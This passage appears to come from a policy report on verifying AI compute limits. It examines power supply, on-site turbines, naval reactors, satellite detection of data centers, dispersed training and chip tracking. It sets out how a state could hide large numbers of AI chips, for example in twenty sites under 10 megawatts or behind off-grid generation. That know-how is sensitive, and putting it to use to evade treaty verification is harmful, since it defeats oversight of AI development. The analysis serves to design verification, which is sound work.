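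At the end of July, the company agreed with the state to remove all its temporary turbines in Southaven, which by then numbered 69 (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026). A permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant is replacing them. Mississippi approved 41 turbines for the plant on March 10 (HNGN, *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven*, 2026), and the permit board upheld the decision in November (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). The permanent turbines average 29 megawatts each, so a verifier must know the turbine models to convert a count into megawatts.

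Gas records would have avoided the dispute over which turbines were permanent and which were mobile. At a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the 495 megawatts in the complaint would burn about 103 million cubic feet of gas a day at full load, and small trailer units would probably need more for the same output. The pipeline's owner would have measured that flow whether or not the turbines had permits.

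On October 30, the judge ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules and let the lawsuit proceed. The Justice Department had tried to have it dismissed, calling such suits a burden on technological growth. If the plaintiffs win, permit files may become a more complete record of turbines on trailers.

### Abilene and Prometheus

The permit documents for Stargate Abilene list the gas plant's capacity as 360 megawatts, but only five of its ten turbines had been installed as of September 2025. If all ten are about the same size, the installed capacity was then around 180 megawatts.

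Epoch AI describes the gas plant as the campus's first source of power, with the grid connection allowing the campus to grow. Even after that connection is complete, the plant's 360 megawatts of turbines would add 30 percent to the 1.2 gigawatts the substations can deliver, enough for about 122,000 more GB200s. An upper bound has to include the turbines until inspectors have disconnected and sealed them, even if the operator intends them only for backup.

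Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, draws about 691 megawatts, according to TechSpot. The estimate is based partly on permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment. The part based on cooling equipment does not depend on where the electricity is generated. If gas turbines with a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour supplied the whole load, they would burn about 144 million cubic feet of gas a day. A pipeline record would show what share of the load the turbines actually supply, which the permits and images cannot show.

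### Planned capacity and US policy

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 behind-the-meter gas plants for American data centers, totaling over 115 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Only 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction. The operating plants could run about 2.8 million H100s at rated power. Cleanview, the source of the operating and construction figures, had counted about 90 gigawatts of announced capacity in June. Since June, operating capacity has nearly doubled and capacity under construction has roughly quadrupled.

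Other trackers report the same trend but count different things. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found 181 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity proposed alongside data centers worldwide, 165 of them in the United States (EconoTimes, *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, 2026). That total may include plants that would also sell power to the grid. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, found that American gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly doubled in six months (Martos, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*).

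Developers will probably build only a fraction of this. TechRadar's *US data center natural gas consumption could surpass Germany and Japan combined* reports a Bloomberg forecast that on-site generation will burn between 2.9 and 3.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day in 2035. At a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, that much gas would generate an average of 14 to 16 gigawatts. The plants now operating or under construction could produce about the same amount running at three-quarters of capacity. The forecaster warns of fairly large error bars, and the number of projects has been growing faster than expected.

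Developers generate electricity on site mainly because approval for a grid connection can take years. Government policy also encourages it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that "bring your own generation" policies may make off-grid power normal. They cite President Trump's plan for self-powered data centers, the ratepayer protection pledge, about which few details were public in March 2026. In Texas, the pause on new grid connections exempts sites that need no connection, which gives developers another reason to build their own plants.

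As a result, being off-grid no longer makes a site look suspicious to a verifier. News coverage is also an unreliable way to find such sites. Cleanview shows a satellite image of one of the largest behind-the-meter plants operating in the country, which recently started up with almost no media attention.

### Backup generators

Nearly every large data center has diesel generators for power cuts. In the United States, these generators need air permits, which list how many there are and the capacity of each. Epoch AI uses the permits to estimate a site's planned size. The generators' total capacity is often enough to supply the site's peak load. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators. At 2.5 megawatts each, a common size, they would supply 595 megawatts.

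That method gives a best estimate and cannot give an upper bound. Epoch AI has found sites whose backup capacity is far below their peak power, and says this is increasingly common among the largest AI data centers. An operator might choose to let training jobs stop during a power cut. If only half the chips at a site have backup power, a verifier who reads the permit as the site's full size will miss the other half.

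A site with 156 megawatts from the grid and 156 megawatts of diesel generators could in principle use both at once, which doubles the capacity bound. This would be difficult to sustain because, at a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the generators would burn about 245,000 gallons of diesel a day, or roughly 30 truckloads.

American air rules also discourage it. A facility that emits more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year faces much heavier permit requirements, and Epoch AI estimates that generators on a gigawatt scale could reach that level in a few hours. Federal rules also require emergency engines to have an hour meter that the operator can't reset, and limit testing and other non-emergency running to 100 hours a year. Spread over a year, 100 hours at 156 megawatts averages 1.8 megawatts, enough for about 2,000 capped H100s. The limit doesn't apply during an emergency, so a verifier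 would have to compare the hour meters with the utility's record of power cuts.

These are legal limits, and a government breaking an international agreement could exempt its own data center from them. The data center would still need fuel deliveries, and its dozens of engines would still produce exhaust.

### Covert generation

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power monitoring would stop a determined state. They note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, and they put the electrical output of each at tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They write that secretly setting up hundreds of megawatts for a training run would not be trivial, but "it seems feasible". One reactor supplying 100 megawatts could run about 57,000 H100s at rated power for years without a utility meter, a pipeline or fuel deliveries.

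The output figure probably overstates the available electricity, because on most American nuclear-powered warships, steam from the reactor drives the propellers directly and only part of the energy becomes electricity. To use the rest, a state would have to install more generators and run heavy cables ashore. Other navies also watch these ships' normal duties closely, so they would probably notice if one stayed at the dock for months.

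The main reply to Scher and Thiergart is that generating electricity on site may hide its source, but it adds to the heat the site must release. A reactor that generates 100 megawatts of electricity gives off about 200 megawatts of waste heat, and the servers turn the 100 megawatts of electricity into heat as well, so the site releases about three times as much heat as the same data center would on the grid. With a gas turbine at a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the total is 264 megawatts, much of it in a plume of hot exhaust. Epoch AI also says that the thousands of people who build the largest data centers could leak information about them.

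The value of heat measurement against undeclared on-site generation depends on whether the verifier already knows where the data center is. At a known site that inspectors can enter, it is decisive, because a heat meter on the pipes from the data halls would also cover chips running on an undeclared reactor. At a hidden site, there is no such meter, and the verifier must first detect the heat from a distance.

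Koopmanschap and Barten think off-grid generation can fairly easily defeat power monitoring at any scale, but they treat satellite and aerial images as a separate check that still works. On land, leaving the grid gives satellites more to find, because turbines, stacks and solar panels are outdoors. A reactor at a naval base is the hardest case for this check. Seawater can carry away the heat of both the reactor and the servers, a large dock already has heavy power equipment, and ships come and go for other reasons. Inspection would also meet the most resistance there, because navies keep the design and fuel of their reactors secret.

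## Chips spread over many sites

A power or heat limit covers only one site, but an owner may have many. If the verifier has an upper bound for each of the *m* sites it knows about, the limit on the owner's total is

*N* ≤ *N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₘ + *N*ₕ

where *N*ₕ is the number of chips running at sites the verifier doesn't know about. Better meters at the known sites lower the other terms and leave *N*ₕ unchanged. An agreement that limits the total for a company or a country therefore needs a way to find unknown sites, or to show that no chips are missing.

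### Dividing 100,000 chips among twenty buildings

Scher and Thiergart illustrate the problem using the example of the 100,000 H100s whose servers draw about 130 megawatts. If the owner divides them equally among 20 data centers, each has 5,000 chips and needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Including switches, storage and cooling, the conversion formula gives 8.7 megawatts of facility power per site.

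The total power is the same, but each site can use a much more ordinary supply. A 130-megawatt load usually needs its own high-voltage line and large substation, while an 8.7-megawatt load can use the cables that already serve factories, hospitals and older data centers. One of the 34.5-kilovolt feeders in the earlier substation example could supply four such sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts each, so an owner could put the chips in an existing building with little visible change outside.

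Scher and Thiergart conclude that a state could probably hide each group of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Liquid cooling might give some sites away, but air can cool some H100s, and they expect a state could disguise the extra cooling equipment fairly easily. Teague and colleagues also consider ordinary-looking industrial buildings a much easier hiding place than the seabed, because normal shipments can deliver the equipment, nobody notices staff coming and going, and there is little unusual construction.

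An owner needs fewer buildings with newer, more efficient chips. At the density Nvidia specifies for its Rubin chips, three 10-megawatt sites would match the computing performance of all 100,000 H100s.

### How visible a site is at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how large a data center must be before it stands out from ordinary buildings. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, close to the 0.90 kilowatts used here for capped chips. At the rated 1.74 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 5,700 H100s.

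| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Same equipment on US commercial buildings | Data centers of at least this power, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers at 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers at 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor area | 1,325 to 30,000 |
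| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor area | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are common only on much larger buildings. Among American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters, 43 percent have one. An analyst who sees a row of towers beside a small building therefore has good reason to look more closely.

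A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard 1-megawatt designs use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container, and its cooling equipment looks like a shop's air conditioning.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, while demand at most commercial buildings falls after closing time. A utility can easily pick out a constant load of 10 megawatts, but it may belong to a paper mill, a chip factory, a university campus or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A 1-megawatt load could also belong to a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone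 exchange, and a 100-kilowatt load resembles those of millions of American businesses.

The data-center counts come from a 2023 survey by Pilz and Heim, who gave the range for 10 megawatts with 70 percent confidence. That range is probably too low because the survey missed some corporate and Chinese sites. The survey has no estimate for 1 megawatt, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only place that count between the counts for the larger and smaller sizes.

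Other detection methods add little to a wide search. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they need permission to enter the airspace. Instruments that detect the vibration of fans and compressors can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but they have to be close to the building, so a verifier must already know where to put them.

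Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts, mainly using satellites, can still find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. If the owner does try to hide them, they think a verifier can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 20 sites in Scher and Thiergart's example are too small to detect reliably even without concealment.

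Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. It shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider the effect of deliberate concealment very uncertain.

### Clymer's satellite classifier

The figure is based on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster.

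Four sites are too few to measure a detection rate. A program that found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites of that size the test included. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent if there were 10 sites, or 90 percent if there were 30.

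The test included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the range that includes a site with 5,000 H100s. A site of 8.7 megawatts could have cooling towers, which would make it conspicuous, or it could use the same chillers as a hospital, so its cooling equipment may not identify it.

A search also depends on the false-alarm rate, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't give for Clymer's program. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings of a suitable size and a program wrongly flags 1 percent of them. Even if it finds all 20 hidden sites, inspectors must check about 1,020 buildings. If electricity records then rule out 95 percent of the wrongly flagged ones, about 70 buildings remain, a manageable number. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining the two methods because a building that looks normal may still draw an unusual amount of power.

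### Data centers missing from public databases

Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a lower figure from earlier Epoch AI data, 15 percent of 20.2 million chips. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a count of chips gives an old chip the same weight as a new one that is several times faster.

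Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's database is probably not secret. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, focuses on the United States and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. It says that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. A company could advertise a 40-megawatt data center on its website, and the database could still omit it because nobody at Epoch AI had studied it.

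Researchers also often know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster.

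Epoch AI's methods for finding data centers would work less well against an owner who was trying to hide them. It discovered Amazon and Microsoft data centers while studying satellite images of a nearby Meta site. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. The first discovery relied on a neighboring project, and the second on news and Amazon's reuse of a design. An owner could avoid this kind of detection by avoiding publicity and using an existing warehouse.

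An agreement would require owners to declare their ordinary data centers, and those declarations would cover most of the sites missing from public databases today. Inspectors could then concentrate on the rest. Until owners make these declarations, a verifier can't treat an unlisted site as suspicious, or treat a list that looks complete as proof that no other sites exist.

### The costs of spreading out

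Chips that train one model together must exchange updates to it, which is much harder between buildings than inside one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* considers a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second, training it with the simplest method of dividing the work would take 5,000 years. An owner must therefore get much faster links, exchange less data, or both.

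A large company could build faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites near gas power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, and finds it technically feasible. The Information reports that Microsoft already has a direct, high-speed connection between its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and an identical one near Atlanta. Both projects are spread out to get electricity, with no attempt to hide them. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan would average 435 megawatts each, far above the size at which satellites can detect data centers well.

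The newest evidence comes from a Google DeepMind method for training one model in distant data centers over slower links, which Douillard (2026) announced in April in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. Each site trains its own copy for many steps before exchanging an update. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than keeping the sites in step and matched the quality of training in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calls the work clear evidence that developers can gather spare chips from several regions, but cautions that its comparison doesn't represent a large-scale effort, which would reserve enough bandwidth in advance. Google had already trained its much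 larger Gemini Ultra model in several data centers over its own fast network. Multi-site training therefore works at full scale over fast links, but the slow-link result comes from a model about a fiftieth the size of the 671-billion-parameter one.

A verifier could also look for traffic on the links between sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from monitoring network traffic, because in an ordinary training run the distinctive traffic stays inside the building. But a run that uses 20 buildings has to send updates between them. Encryption hides the contents of the updates but not their size and timing, so to hide the run, the owner would also have to add misleading traffic or vary the schedule.

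Cost is unlikely to stop a state from spreading its chips over many sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that a government could easily afford to divide training among 20 sites, even if that made it 30 percent more expensive. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, each site of 5,000 H100s would cost about $280 million, and all 20 would cost $5.5 billion. An extra 30 percent would be about $1.7 billion.

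Secrecy is harder to buy, because every extra site adds people and deliveries. If each site has a probability *q* of being found in a year, and the discoveries are independent, the probability that a verifier finds at least one of *n* sites is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a verifier has a 5 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites, it has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one site would directly expose only a twentieth of the chips, though staff, purchase records or network links could lead inspectors to the others. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records might reveal a hidden site.

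Very small sites make this problem much worse for the owner. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an owner who keeps every group of chips below the draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100s. MIRI, the research institute that proposed the treaty, calculates that a large training run would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to install and repair equipment. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would report the operation. Even if a verifier had only a 0.1 percent chance per year of finding any given site, it would almost certainly find at least one of the 6,250 groups needed for 100,000 H100s.

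MIRI also proposes a change to the registration limit that would make such a network more expensive. The draft limits a group's computing speed, which allows about 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in place of 16 H100s. The new version would also limit total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, so a group could have only 16 of the 80-gigabyte A100s. MIRI says the change would nearly double the cost of a secret training run and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulation that extends small published experiments to much larger runs.

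An owner trying to avoid detection by both satellites and informers is probably safer with a few dozen sites just below 10 megawatts than with one huge data center or thousands of tiny ones. The twenty buildings in Scher and Thiergart's example need few enough people for a state to select them carefully, and each building is small enough to resemble a factory.

### Regional and national electricity totals

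A verifier who can't find the individual sites could look for their combined demand in a country's electricity figures by subtracting the known uses from the total, as the CIA economists did for the Urals. They were looking for a very large load. The uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk alone used nearly 4 percent of the Soviet Union's average demand of about 27 gigawatts. The same share of American demand today would be more than 18 gigawatts, enough to run about 10 million H100s at rated power.

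By comparison, 130 megawatts is tiny. The table uses round figures for average demand and assumes the verifier can predict ordinary consumption to within 1 percent, which would be very accurate.

| Grid | Average demand | 130 MW as a share | H100s that a 1% error could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 GW | 0.03% | 2.9 million |
| Main Texas grid | 55 GW | 0.24% | 316,000 |
| Iceland | 2.2 GW | 6% | 13,000 |

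The last column uses the rated 1.74 kilowatts per chip, and with capped chips the numbers would nearly double.

Normal variation in demand is much larger than the signal in the first two rows. Forecasts of the next day's demand commonly miss by about 2 percent, mostly because of the weather. In Texas that is 1.1 gigawatts, more than eight times the demand of the 100,000 H100s. Averaging over a year removes much of the weather's effect but not the uncertainty about how much power customers are using. If American cryptocurrency mines changed their power use by 1.3 percent of their estimated capacity, demand would change by 130 megawatts.

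Grid losses add to the uncertainty. Power lines and transformers in the United States turn about 5 percent of the electricity they carry, roughly 25 gigawatts, into heat. Utilities estimate much of this loss, and an error of half a percent of the total loss would be 125 megawatts.

Even with perfect totals, subtracting known uses from national consumption would miss a data center that bought grid power under a false description. If a warehouse company reports that its 8.7 megawatts run freezers, that power appears in both the national total and the list of known uses, so none of it is left unexplained. Subtraction can detect only power that is in the total but has no reported use, so it would also miss an off-grid site, whose power is in neither.

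Electricity totals become more useful as the area they cover gets smaller. Iceland is a favorable case because 130 megawatts is a large share of its demand, and a few aluminum smelters with their own meters use most of the rest. In a larger country, the verifier could examine local substations instead. A substation that serves a small town might carry 30 megawatts on average, so one site of 5,000 H100s would raise its load by nearly a third. Customer records would be better, because inspectors could list every undeclared customer with a constant load above 5 megawatts and visit the ones they couldn't explain. Both checks need the utility's cooperation, and a state hiding data centers could refuse it or falsify the data.

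### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, partly because small sites are hard to find. Inspectors would count the existing chips once, then use cameras or signals from the chips to check that they stayed where their owner had declared them.

Scher and Thiergart give two further reasons. First, an agreement on AI is about AI chips, and most data centers have none. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center electricity went to non-AI computing. Second, a rule that opened every site above 5 megawatts to inspectors would meet political resistance and bring little benefit, because it would include many sites with no connection to AI, among them government sites with secret networks.

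The chip industry is also much more concentrated than the data-center industry. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that an agreement would need to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect this method to keep working when the permitted number of chips falls, because inspectors would follow each chip separately.

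Chip tracking also has serious gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing and could fill 132 sites of 5,000 H100s. Indictments and news investigations directly support nearly 300,000. Export controls never followed every chip after its sale, so a system that did should lose fewer. But its records would still omit any chips already missing when an agreement began.

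A state could also start diverting chips before an agreement. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an agreement between the United States and China. If China competently diverted chips starting a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. That is at most 1.4 percent only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents, so the estimate describes a future year with many more chips than today. The group says its members disagreed and remain very uncertain.

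Power data can catch some failures of chip tracking because the two fail for different reasons. A stolen secret key might let an owner falsify a chip's location, and smugglers can forge shipping papers, but neither affects the electricity the chip uses. If an owner moves 5,000 working H100s from a declared site to a hidden one, the declared site's demand falls by as much as 8.7 megawatts. Its meter could show the drop months before the next count of serial numbers. The owner could replace the missing load with electric heaters, but inspectors would have a good chance of noticing that many heaters.

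Power also limits how well an owner can hide chips that have disappeared from the records. A million H100s, each capped at 500 watts, would need about 900 megawatts of facility power. If satellites could find every site above 10 megawatts, the owner would need at least 90 smaller sites, each with its own staff, supply and network links. Nine sites would be enough to hide 100,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart favor monitoring both chips and data-center construction, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable between rival states. They think watching data centers may be enough for a government regulating companies in its own country. Such a government can demand customer records from every utility, and a company has fewer ways than a state to obtain power in secret.
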